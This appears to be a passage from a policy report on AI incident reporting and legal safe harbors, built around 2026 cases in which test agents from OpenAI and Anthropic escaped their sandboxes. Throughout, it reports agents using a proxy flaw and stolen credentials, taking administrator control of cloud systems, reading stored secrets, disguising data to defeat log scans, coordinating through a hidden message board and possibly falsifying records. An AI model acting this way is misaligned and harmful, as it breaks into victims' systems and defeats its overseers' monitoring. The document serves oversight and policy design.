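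An AI arrangement could copy two provisions of NIS2. Under the first, notifying an authority does not by itself increase an organization's liability. Under the second, organizations can report near misses voluntarily without incurring obligations they would not otherwise have had. This addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that informal sharing will trigger formal duties.

### One report for several authorities

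A developer can satisfy most of these laws with the same facts. Suppose all of them had applied to the malicious package that Anthropic identified on Friday, July 24, and the incident had met every definition.

| Recipient | Deadline | What it needs besides the first notice |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organizations and PyPI | That evening | Details of their own systems and data |
| New York and Illinois | Monday, July 27 | In New York, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use |
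| EU AI Office | Wednesday, July 29 | The harm, the chain of events and the response |
| California | Saturday, August 8 | Why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use |

The developer could write one factual report and attach a short cover sheet for each authority. The legal argument about whether the incident meets the definition would go in the cover sheet, so a dispute over California law wouldn't delay the hospital's notice. The channel's rules should state that sending a notice is not an admission that the incident was legally reportable.

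The three-stage report suits these laws well. California and New York let developers amend their first reports. The EU code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days after it ends. It also calls for a root cause analysis, including how safeguards failed, and for related patterns such as near misses. This is closer to the causal account than anything in the state laws, which require little more than a date and a "short and plain statement".

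Federal rules could replace some of the state filings, unless Congress overrides the state laws first. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as their own. A developer that opts in then meets the state's reporting duty by meeting the federal standard. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of each report when filing it federally (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). In Illinois, the agency must designate equivalent federal rules.

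Because a guidance document can qualify, a state could in principle designate the voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October, if it found them strict enough and meant to address catastrophic risk. These practices are broader than the state definitions because they cover agents that compromise their operator's controls even when nobody outside is affected. Under the California and New York laws, the guidance would become binding on a developer that opted in, since failing to meet the designated standard would then violate state law.

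### Why the reports stop at the authorities

Even a perfect legal report in July would not by itself have alerted Hugging Face. California's emergency office may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office may send them to other government bodies. Neither state's law requires the authority to tell the organization whose systems the agent entered, or to warn other developers. Under the EU code, developers should identify the victim or affected group in their report, but that report also goes to officials.

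These laws exist for oversight, and confidentiality helps persuade companies to write frankly. If an agency passed a developer's report to the developer's competitors, it might receive less detailed reports afterward. The states will publish anonymized summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but no one can learn from a yearly summary which credentials to replace. The New York and Illinois laws also expressly bar private lawsuits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, so a victim can't use them to sue a developer for failing to report. California's law has no express bar, but only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties.

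Some of the data rules for victims do require them to tell others about a breach. A company that processes personal data for a client must tell the client without undue delay, and people at high risk must be told too. These duties depend on an existing relationship, such as that between a cloud service and its customer, which is missing when an agent breaks into a stranger's server.

Authorities could close part of the gap by adding questions to their reporting forms. California's law lists what its form must include but doesn't forbid other questions. The form could ask whether the developer has told every affected organization, when a person at each one confirmed receipt, and why any confirmation is missing. If a confirmation date was blank, an official could call that organization. This would help only with incidents that developers report, and the current definitions leave out most break-ins.

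Developers could go further without a new law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and penalizes them for not following it. A developer could promise in its framework to notify any organization its agents enter within a day and to answer matching requests within one working day. The California Attorney General could then arguably seek a penalty if the developer broke that promise. However, a court might decide that the framework binds a developer only on catastrophic risks. The developer could also remove the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so its competitors' customers would notice.

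## Drafting the legal protection

A developer that promises to notify victims within a day will want to know how those victims could use the notice against it in court. Lawmakers can reduce this risk with a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from specified consequences if it meets certain conditions. The narrowest safe harbor covers only the act of sending the warning, while the broadest also excuses the developer from paying for the damage the incident caused.

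### From protecting the warning to excusing the break-in

| What the law protects | What the developer gains | What the victim loses | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act of sharing | Nobody can sue over the warning | Almost nothing | Sending indicators |
| The report, by keeping it out of court | Freedom to explain its own mistakes | The developer's admissions as evidence | Writing a candid account |
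| Prompt disclosure, with lower penalties | A smaller fine | No money, since fines go to the state | Searching early and coming forward |
| The incident itself, with immunity | No claims for damages | Compensation | Reporting, but not prevention |

CISA 2015 provides a safe harbor for the act of sharing a warning, but the warning can still be used as evidence in a hospital's lawsuit. A lawyer who would delete a sentence about an ignored alert therefore still has the same reason to do so.

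Keeping the report out of court removes that reason. The hospital could still prove its case from logs, staff messages and testimony, but it couldn't show a jury the explanation the developer wrote afterward. A large company's lawyers can reconstruct most of that explanation from the evidence, but a small software firm may not be able to afford months of document requests. Lawmakers can reduce this disadvantage by letting victims read the report and use it to decide which records to request. Developers' lawyers will object that a guide to the evidence is nearly as damaging as an admission, and sometimes they will be right. But without this access, the protection would mostly hurt the victims who can least afford to investigate.

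The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is a well-developed example of lower penalties for disclosure. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and generally fixes it within 60. The company still has to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule, and it gets no discount if the violation caused serious harm. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that reported themselves and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. (Companies that volunteer may already have been planning to improve.)

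The value of a discount depends on the size of the fine. Halving California's maximum fine would hardly affect a decision at OpenAI, but a discount on an EU fine, which can rise with worldwide sales, would matter much more.

Some people also support immunity for the incident itself. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, wants a safe harbor for AI companies that adopt recognized standards for security and adversarial testing. The proposal is modeled on the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits claims against sellers of approved anti-terrorism products after an attack. Congress worried that companies would not sell such products if one attack could bankrupt them. But that law deals with harm caused by terrorists, while the developers' own tests caused the harm in the 2026 incidents. A developer can also meet a written standard and still leave an internet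 connection open.

### Would protection let careless developers escape?

The main objection to any safe harbor is that it creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else bears the cost. A developer that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to monitor the agents. Lawsuits also bring out facts that no company would volunteer, because courts can order companies to hand over their records.

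Studies of medicine give mixed evidence on whether liability makes people careful. Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020) and found that most showed no link between a greater risk of lawsuits and better care. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue. These patients received about 5% less intensive care, with no measurable effect on their health. But in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zabinski and Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually increased after five states capped damages.

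Unlike AI developers, doctors also answer to licensing boards, and their insurers pay most claims. Lawsuits may therefore affect doctors less than they would developers, so the medical studies are weak support for giving developers immunity.

Liability can make a developer careful only if victims learn who harmed them. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 10% to 2%. The monitoring prevents an expected $4 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the developer saves only the part of that $4 million it would have paid to victims.

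| Rule | Chance that the victim learns who did it | Chance that it then recovers its loss | Developer's saving from monitoring | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice and no protection | 30% | 80% | $0.96 million | No |
| Notice, with the report kept out of court | 90% | 70% | $2.52 million | Yes |
| Notice, with immunity for the incident | 90% | 0% | $0 | No |
| Notice, with no protection | 90% | 80% | $2.88 million | Yes |

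Keeping the report out of court slightly weakens each claim, but more victims can bring one, so the developer takes more care than it would with no rule. The last row, in which a duty to notify works best by itself, supports opponents of any protection only if developers obey the duty equally well with and without protection. If fear of lawsuits led some developers to stay silent, so that victims learned the truth only 60% of the time, the saving would fall to $1.92 million and the developer would not buy the monitoring. A low chance of discovery is realistic, since two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

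Immunity fails whatever the chance of discovery, because the developer never pays.

### Hospitals' protected reports

The closest US precedent for keeping candid reports out of court is the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals, and it recommended protecting reports of these errors.

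Under the Act, a hospital collects reports of errors and near misses in a separate internal system. It can send them to a patient safety organization, an outside body that compares reports from many hospitals and returns advice. Plaintiffs can't obtain these reports or use them as evidence in state or federal court. The privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills or anything else the hospital keeps outside that system. In a criminal case, a judge can read a report privately and release it if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The Act doesn't require the hospital to tell the patient about the error.

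Participation grew slowly. The rule that put the Act into practice took effect only in January 2009, and the national database for combining reports opened in 2019. That year, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. About 80% of these hospitals said the feedback had helped prevent further harm, but they were judging their own programs. Hospitals also had a reason to join besides the privilege. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, health plans on the insurance exchanges may contract with a hospital of more than 50 beds only if it uses a patient safety evaluation system or a comparable safety program.

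Courts have disagreed about what the privilege covers, especially when a hospital would have needed the same document for another purpose.

| Year | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Illinois appeals court | The pharmacy chain Walgreens could withhold reports of medication errors from a state regulator |
| 2014 | Kentucky Supreme Court | The privilege did not cover an incident report that state rules required |
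| 2017 | Florida Supreme Court | The Act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse incidents |
| 2024 | Federal appeals court in Atlanta | A document could keep the privilege even if it also served another purpose |

In 2016 the department issued guidance that records created to meet an outside legal duty were not privileged. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that sent the same first notice to a victim, a regulator and other developers could lose its protection. An AI statute should explicitly protect a report that also satisfies a legal duty, and bind state courts, where many negligence claims would be brought.

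Nobody seems to have isolated the Act's effect on patients. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm from their care in October 2008, and 25% in October 2018. A 2022 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found larger improvements between 2010 and 2019 among patients with conditions such as heart attacks and pneumonia. Neither study compared similar hospitals with and without the privilege.

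An older finding by the inspector general suggests that legal protection helps only people who know they have something to disclose. In 2008, just before hospitals could start using the Act, their internal reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm to patients, mostly because staff didn't think the events were something to report. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgment on June 27 when they let the test continue.

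### Conditions that a careless developer would fail

Lawmakers can attach conditions to the protection so that a developer has to earn it.

| Condition | Problem it prevents | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first notice | Waiting to see whether anyone finds out | A developer that never searches may never start the clock |
| Completeness, with a duty to correct | Disclosing the harmless half | Nobody knows everything on the first day |
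| Notice to victims first | Telling regulators or the press while the victim waits | The developer may not be able to identify every victim |
| Preserved logs | Destroying the evidence on which a victim's claim depends | The developer may never have recorded the event |
| No cover for recklessness or concealment | Using the protection to excuse the worst conduct | Lawyers can't be sure in advance what a court will call reckless |
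| Loss of protection for false statements | Filing a misleading report to obtain immunity | Falsehood is hard to prove without access to the developer |

A developer that reports a day late should not lose all its legal protection, because it would then have no legal reason to come forward once the deadline had passed. It could instead lose its discount on fines but still keep the report from being used as evidence in court, as long as it notifies the victim before the victim or an authority asks.

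Completeness should mean including what the developer knows at each stage of the three-stage report, and correcting mistakes when it learns of them.

Telling victims first may not cost developers as much as their lawyers expect. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. According to a 2010 study, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims in the state may have been falling anyway. A company with a damaged server may also be less forgiving than a patient who trusts their doctor, or more forgiving if the damage is easy to repair.

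Recklessness, meaning that a company knew of a serious risk and ignored it, is the hardest condition to draft. It is better to withhold the fine discount from a reckless developer but keep protecting its report, so that the plaintiff has to prove recklessness from the logs, messages and witnesses. If recklessness let the plaintiff use the report, a developer would have the least protection when describing its worst failures, and Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers already discouraged written reports of such failures. A developer that lies or destroys evidence should lose all of its protection, because it can easily avoid doing either.

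These conditions answer much of the moral-hazard objection if the law protects only the report or reduces only the fine, because a careless developer still has to tell its victims that they have a claim and pay them. The conditions answer the objection much less well if the law grants immunity for the incident itself. A developer that skimped on monitoring and let its agents break into a hospital's systems would then owe the hospital nothing, as long as it reported the incident promptly and honestly.

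A safe harbor can't prevent willful ignorance, whatever its conditions, because a developer that doesn't keep or search its logs will rarely have anything to report. Lawmakers would need to impose a separate duty to monitor agents and keep records, with a penalty for neglecting it.

### The privacy objection

Privacy advocates opposed CISA 2015 because companies could give the government too much information about their customers. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2015 that a sharing law without adequate privacy protections would be a surveillance law in disguise. CNAS argues that a decade of practice has largely settled this concern, and the inspectors general's review of the Act supports that view.

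That record comes mostly from exchanging web addresses and malware signatures. An agent's log can contain a user's private conversation with the model, or pages of the hospital records that the agent read. A developer that sends such a log to another developer spreads the victim's data further, and the people in the records won't know. The Act's rule on removing personal information is a reasonable start. For agent logs, the law should also require the developer to give each victim only the part of the log about that victim, and to remove user conversations and victims' records before sending the log to other developers. The government should not be able to use the remaining data to investigate customers who had nothing to do with the incident.

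### Warner's voluntary channel

Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on voluntary incident reports on July 21, the same day OpenAI acknowledged its role in the break-in, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill, S. 5061, had no cosponsors as of August, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) would give the standards institute NIST a year to set up a channel for reporting confirmed or suspected incidents. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could use it. A safety incident would be any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment. This definition would probably include the July break-in and could include the May sighting, because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.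 NIST would identify the causes and publish selected incidents in a database, naming those affected only if they agreed.

The Warner bill would exempt the reports from public-records requests and preserve any legal privilege that already applied to them. But this part of the bill wouldn't stop anyone from suing over a report or using it as evidence. The bill would also require NIST to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, without requiring anyone to notify or consult the affected organization.

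The bill does bar some lawsuits in a separate section on a pilot program run by the National Security Agency. The program would let companies that supply AI to federal agencies exchange information, mainly about foreign threats to AI systems. A warning that a developer's own agent had entered a hospital's computer systems would probably not qualify.

The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes the bill's voluntary reporting channel as modeled on aviation. However, the bill leaves out the waiver of penalties that gives pilots a personal reason to report. The channel might collect useful accounts from researchers and from developers that were going to disclose anyway, but it gives reluctant developers little new reason to report.

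### The FRONTIER Act's duty to report

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory system. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to consider it in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

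Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. The bill's definition resembles California's but would also cover theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model when nobody died or was injured. The July break-in would very likely qualify as loss of control. The May sighting and Anthropic's three incidents are less certain to qualify because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A short definition, such as a model reaching a system that its developer did not intend it to reach, would settle most of these cases.

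The fine would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that failed to report an incident for 30 days could therefore owe $30 million, much more than under the state laws. However, the bill doesn't reduce the fine for developers that come forward or stop plaintiffs from using their reports in court. It limits access to incident reports to officials who need them, but its explicit exemption from public-records requests covers only assessments by independent auditors. Unlike officials in California and New York, Commerce would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold incident reports.

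The sponsors included immunity only for licensed auditors. If an auditor had assessed a model that later caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only over death or serious physical injury that resulted from willful misconduct. They would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Developers would remain liable for their agents' break-ins.

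The bill would also preempt, or override, state laws that require AI developers to report incidents to a government body. Victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. It is less clear whether states could require developers to notify victims. The bill also preempts state rules about disclosing certain information on catastrophic risk to "any State, member of the public, or other person", and a developer could argue that a notice explaining what its agent could do falls into that category. Congress could prevent this dispute by explicitly preserving state duties to notify victims.

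Scott Peters, a cosponsor, prefers uniform standards to fifty sets of state rules, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI objects to the preemption of state rules and to the lack of an avenue for whistleblowers. The bill would, however, let members of the public submit confidential incident reports, and presumably employees could too, but it wouldn't stop a developer from firing an employee who did.

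*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes another House bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. If the bill covered capabilities that had not yet caused an incident, the department could learn about some dangers earlier than under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule.

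### Extending CISA 2015 to AI

Congress could also add AI to the existing sharing law. CNAS wants the law to name signs of distillation attacks, such as unusual patterns of queries, and to cover defensive techniques more explicitly. Clinton would extend the same kind of protection to AI incident data, such as model vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt training data. Most of these examples, like distillation attacks, are attacks on developers. Congress would also have to name test settings and the handling of earlier alerts in the law to remove the doubts about the 2026 incidents.

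Such an amendment would make it safer for developers to exchange lessons, and would extend the law's existing antitrust exemption to those exchanges. Victims could still use the lessons as evidence in a lawsuit unless Congress added a rule against it.

The politics are difficult even without that addition. A June draft of broader AI legislation would have extended CISA 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has no such provision. CNAS reports that Senator Rand Paul has sought to remove CISA 2015's liability protections.

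| Proposal | Gap it would close | Gaps it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | No statutory channel for voluntary reports of near misses | Use of reports in court, notice to victims |
| FRONTIER Act | State definitions that usually require death, injury or catastrophe | Use of reports in court, notice to victims, a clear public-records exemption |
| CISA 2015 with AI terms | Doubt about which AI information developers can safely share | Use of reports in court, notice to victims |

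Congress could combine three measures. The FRONTIER Act's penalty would give developers a reason to report, and an updated CISA 2015 would protect their exchanges with each other. The third, a provision linking protection in court to notifying the victim, still has to be drafted.

### A specimen clause

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any bill. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

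| Text | Reason |
|---|---|
| This section covers reports about an AI agent that exceeded its developer's limits, or may have entered a system without permission. | Near misses count, and nobody has to confirm harm first. |
| Nobody may sue over the sending or receipt of a covered report. | Vendors and victims need this protection as well as developers. |
| In a claim for damages, nobody may use the report or its drafts to prove the sender's fault. This applies in every state and federal court, even if a law required the report or the sender published it. | The developer can explain missed warnings, send one report to everyone and publish it. |
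| Logs, messages, contracts and witnesses remain available as evidence. The affected organization may use the report to find them. | A developer can't hide a fact by putting it in a protected report. |
| The developer must notify each affected organization within 24 hours of having reason to suspect an intrusion there, and before telling the public. It must explain the cause within 60 days and promptly correct any errors. | The victim can act quickly, and the developer has time to investigate. |
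| The developer must keep the relevant logs for at least three years. | The victim's claim depends on them. |
| If the developer came forward before anyone asked and met every deadline, a regulator must halve its fine. A reckless developer gets no discount. | Speed earns something extra, while a late report can still stay out of court. |
| A developer loses all protection if it knowingly misleads a recipient, destroys records, fails to notify a victim it has identified, or makes its help conditional on secrecy. | A developer can avoid each of these, so the rule shouldn't deter an honest one. |
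| Senders must remove personal information that the recipient does not need. Government may use the rest only to respond to the incident and find who caused it. | Agent logs may contain the private data of users and victims. |
| Nothing here limits an affected organization's right to compensation. | The developer still has a financial reason to prevent break-ins. |
| This section expires after six years. Reports sent before then stay protected. | Congress has to review the results, but a lapse can't expose old reports. |

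The clause keeps a report out of damages claims only, so regulators could still use it to establish a violation. Some developers would therefore write less frankly. But if regulators couldn't use the reports either, a developer could keep an embarrassing fact from being used against it just by reporting it, and a victim without the money to sue would have nobody to act on its behalf.

Under this clause, OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face on July 20 would probably have met the 24-hour deadline, because OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials that day. Hugging Face could have sued and used the staff messages from June 27 as evidence, but not the August report. Anthropic let a weekend pass before notifying anyone, so it would have lost the discount on any fine, though its report would still have been kept out of court. To get the discount, it would have needed staff who could find and call the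 victims on a Saturday.

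## Testing the arrangement

A safe harbor that expires after six years gives Congress a chance to review it, but that review will be useful only if someone has recorded whether victims heard about incidents sooner. The federal agencies in GAO's 2023 review could not say whether their methods of sharing worked. Whoever sets up a channel for sharing AI incidents should therefore decide how to measure its results before it opens.

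### Five measures

| Measure | Result for the Hugging Face break-in | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days from the developer's first internal sign to its first notice to the victim | 55 from the May sighting, 23 from the June 27 alert, 1 from the July 19 alert | The developer decides what counts as a sign |
| Time from a victim's query to a match | None, because Hugging Face had nowhere to send a query | A developer that misses a match never enters the average |
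| Share of incidents that the responsible developer found first | 0 of 1 | It rises when victims are unable to notice anything |
| Share of the final account that was in the early one | 5 of 10 selected facts | A developer can score 100% by never adding anything |
| Share of reports that come from the most active member | Unknown | That member may have the best monitoring or the most incidents |

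Anthropic would score very well on the third measure because it found the break-ins from its own tests before any victim complained. But the two organizations it reached in July had noticed nothing, so that score would partly reflect their weak monitoring.

The fourth measure should compare the final public account with what the developer first told the channel privately. Most of what OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 is not public, so the result in the table uses OpenAI's July 21 post. In that post, OpenAI disclosed whose models were responsible, which test they were taking, which safeguards were off, that the models had escaped through an unknown flaw in a package proxy, and that they had used stolen credentials. OpenAI left out the name of the flawed product, the accounts on other services, the agents' message board, the earlier warnings, and the decision to let the June run continue.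 The score depends on which ten facts are checked, so the channel should fix the list in advance, perhaps using the fields of the staged report.

This score also does not measure accuracy. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its description of the datasets involved and its account of who ran the outside system the agents used as a base. A company that cared too much about its score might avoid such corrections.

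For the fifth measure, members that report no incidents matter more than members that do. A company that runs thousands of agent tests and reports no incidents for a year should have to explain how it looked for them.

The total number of reports is easy to publish but, as with pilots' reports to NASA, it rises both when developers are more candid and when more incidents occur. Incidents that outsiders discover can help separate the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers report 40 incidents in a year, and that victims and researchers independently find 10, 4 of which developers had already reported. This suggests that developers report about 40% of incidents and that about 100 occurred in total.

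The next year, developers report 60. If they had already reported 6 of the 10 incidents that outsiders found, the estimated total is still 100, and developers have become more candid. If they had reported only 4 of the 10, the estimate rises to 150, and the agents are causing more incidents. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that developers and outsiders find incidents independently, but both are more likely to find the dramatic ones, so the real total is probably higher than the estimate.

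### Replaying July 2026

Suppose the following rules had been in force since May. If a developer's staff cannot show within four hours that an agent stayed within its limits, the developer sends other developers a near-miss notice within a day. It answers a matching request within one working day. Once it has reason to suspect that its agent entered someone's systems, it sends a first notice within 24 hours, a technical account within a week and a causal account within 30 days.

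The replay also needs some assumptions about people:

- The OpenAI team that saw unauthorized internet access in late May saw it on May 26 and reported it.
- Hugging Face sent its indicators to every developer on Tuesday, July 14, two days before it went public.
- OpenAI could search its logs for those indicators within a working day.
- The other developers read the notices they received.

| Step | What happened | Under the arrangement | Days gained | What the gain depends on |
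|---|---|---|---|---|
| May sighting | Other developers could first read about escaping agents on July 21 | Near-miss notice on May 27 | 55 | A rule, and staff who follow it |
| June 27 alert | The same | Near-miss notice on June 28 | 23 | A rule |
| July 5 alert | The same, though OpenAI told JFrog on July 6 | Near-miss notice on July 6 | 15 | A rule |
| Link to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 | Match on July 15 | 5 | Hugging Face noticing the right indicators, then a rule |
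| Technical account | Talk at Black Hat on August 5 | July 27 | 9 | A rule |
| Causal account | Report on August 26 | August 19 | 7 | A rule |

The gains can't be added together because the first three rows describe different chances to send the same warning, and because the rows have different recipients. The first notice to Hugging Face has no row because OpenAI sent it the day it found the evidence.

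The near-miss notices gain the most time, but it is least clear how anyone would have used that time. Someone at OpenAI had noticed a problem on all three occasions, so a rule could have made a difference. But an earlier notice might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on July 5, but its agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. A pause on June 27 could have ended the same way unless somebody had also asked about the message board.

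The May notice might not have reached Hugging Face either. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that wrote files to Hugging Face that day reached the internet by a route other than the Artifactory flaw. To find them, OpenAI would have had to search beyond what its team had spotted.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule than the four-hour one. When staff receive a serious alert from its monitoring of models' reasoning, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was genuine, so this rule would probably have stopped the run.

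The five days gained by the matching request depend on when Hugging Face could have sent it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which puts the last recovered action at 14:14 UTC on July 13. While stopping the agents, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from their outside base, and by July 16 it had used AI to extract indicators from the full log. So it could plausibly have sent the request on July 14, though nobody has said when it first saw the hostname of OpenAI's server. A request on Thursday, July 16, would have gained three days, and one on Friday would have gained none, because the answer would have been due on Monday, July 20, when the two companies made the connection anyway.

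A match on July 15 would also have helped OpenAI, which could have stopped the tests four days earlier than it did. That would have been before July 19, when its agents took administrator control of part of the company's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets.

The assumption about searching OpenAI's logs is safer for some indicators than for others. To match the hostname, OpenAI only had to recognize the name of its own server. Stolen credentials are harder to match, because the agents disguised much of their data. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. A developer that searched only for plain text could honestly report no match even though the credentials were in its logs.

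Better monitoring would have helped more than the matching request. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff by July 10, ten days before the company told Hugging Face and early enough for staff to prevent the break-in if they had acted. But OpenAI made that estimate when it already knew what to look for. Hugging Face might also have noticed the attack sooner. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, but the company did not connect them or give them a high enough priority.

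### The break-ins nobody had noticed

Under the same rules, Anthropic would have notified its victims by Saturday, July 25, instead of Monday, July 27. For the organization that had been waiting since April, this would have shortened a wait of at least 88 days by two days. The near-miss rule would not have helped, because nobody had seen anything to report. Matching requests would not have helped either, because a victim that has noticed nothing doesn't send one.

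A warning from OpenAI might have helped indirectly. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, so a near-miss notice on July 6 could have led it to start 15 days earlier. But the notice would have described trouble on OpenAI's own server, which is less alarming than a break-in at another company, so Anthropic might not have acted on it.

Even a deliberate search can miss an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems in January. The July search of 141,006 test runs missed it, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, at least six months after it happened.

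For incidents like these, developers need to check that a test is sealed before it starts, keep the records and search them regularly. If a developer searched all its new records once a month and the search caught everything, an incident would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average and 31 at most. The January case is a reason to doubt that one search would catch everything.

### Rehearsals

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two on AI in 2024, with companies, federal agencies and international partners. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists two aims: to find opportunities to share information and to work out how companies and government should cooperate. CISA intended the lessons for its playbook, which fits incidents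 involving AI agents poorly. An exercise for those incidents needs a different scenario, in which the developer's own agent is the intruder and the victim has never heard of the channel for sharing information.

Talking through an incident helps settle who calls whom. It is much less useful for testing the judgment that failed on June 27, because everyone in the room already knows they are dealing with an incident. The organizers need to test people's judgment during an ordinary shift instead. Similarly, OpenAI's August plan includes automated probes that regularly check whether its technical controls work.

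A live drill could run over a long weekend.

| Time | What the organizers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5 p.m. | Slip an ambiguous alert in among the on-call team's real ones | Whether anyone escalates it within four hours |
| Saturday, 3 a.m. | Have a developer notify a volunteer clinic | Time until someone with authority confirms |
| Saturday, noon | Have the clinic send every developer a matching request for a harmless marker, planted in one developer's logs both in plain text and in encoded form | Who finds which copy, and how fast |
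| Monday, 9 a.m. | Reveal that the first notice named the wrong server | Whether the correction reaches everyone who received the notice |
| Tuesday | Ask the developer's lawyers to clear the technical account | What they remove, and how long they take |

One senior person at each organization should know about the drill in advance, so the clinic doesn't shut down its systems and nobody ignores a real emergency. The on-call staff should not know the date. An evaluation vendor should also take part, since in July Irregular knew about a fault that affected more than one of its clients.

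A good drill result would show only that the channel can handle the incidents its organizers thought of. Few organizers would have written a drill in which agents use a package server to leave messages for each other. They should therefore base each new drill on a recent near miss, preferably one from a different developer.

### Checking completeness without publishing secrets

An outside auditor has to check whether a developer is withholding real incidents, because a drill cannot reveal this. The auditor mainly needs access to the developer's records and its list of reported incidents. Finding out why an agent misbehaved is a broader job. METR wants investigators doing that work to be able to run the models, interview staff and search training data, and it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

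The auditor should begin by asking how the developer searched for incidents. BTW Media suggests asking which transcripts and network logs the company had kept, what detection rules it used and what period the search covered. It also warns against turning Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs into a failure rate, because the runs used different models, tests and settings.

Next, the auditor can compare two sets of records. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board at OpenAI and looked for the run that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. As a rule of thumb, an auditor who traces all 100 randomly chosen messages to their runs can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all messages come from runs missing from the records.

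Random samples are poor at finding rare events, however. Only six of the runs that Anthropic searched in July led to the break-ins it found. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A better test is to plant harmless imitations of an incident in the records and see how many the developer's search finds. If it finds 15 of 20, it probably misses about a quarter of similar incidents. If the same search found three real incidents, the auditor should suspect a fourth. The test works only if the imitations are about as hard to find as real incidents.

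The auditor must also check whether the agents could have changed the records. Wijk and colleagues found false records of agents' commands in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, all from small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after its agents had gained administrator control of the system holding it, so the reviewers could not rule out that the agents had altered some entries. An auditor should compare such records with logs the agents could not reach, such as the victim's or a network provider's.

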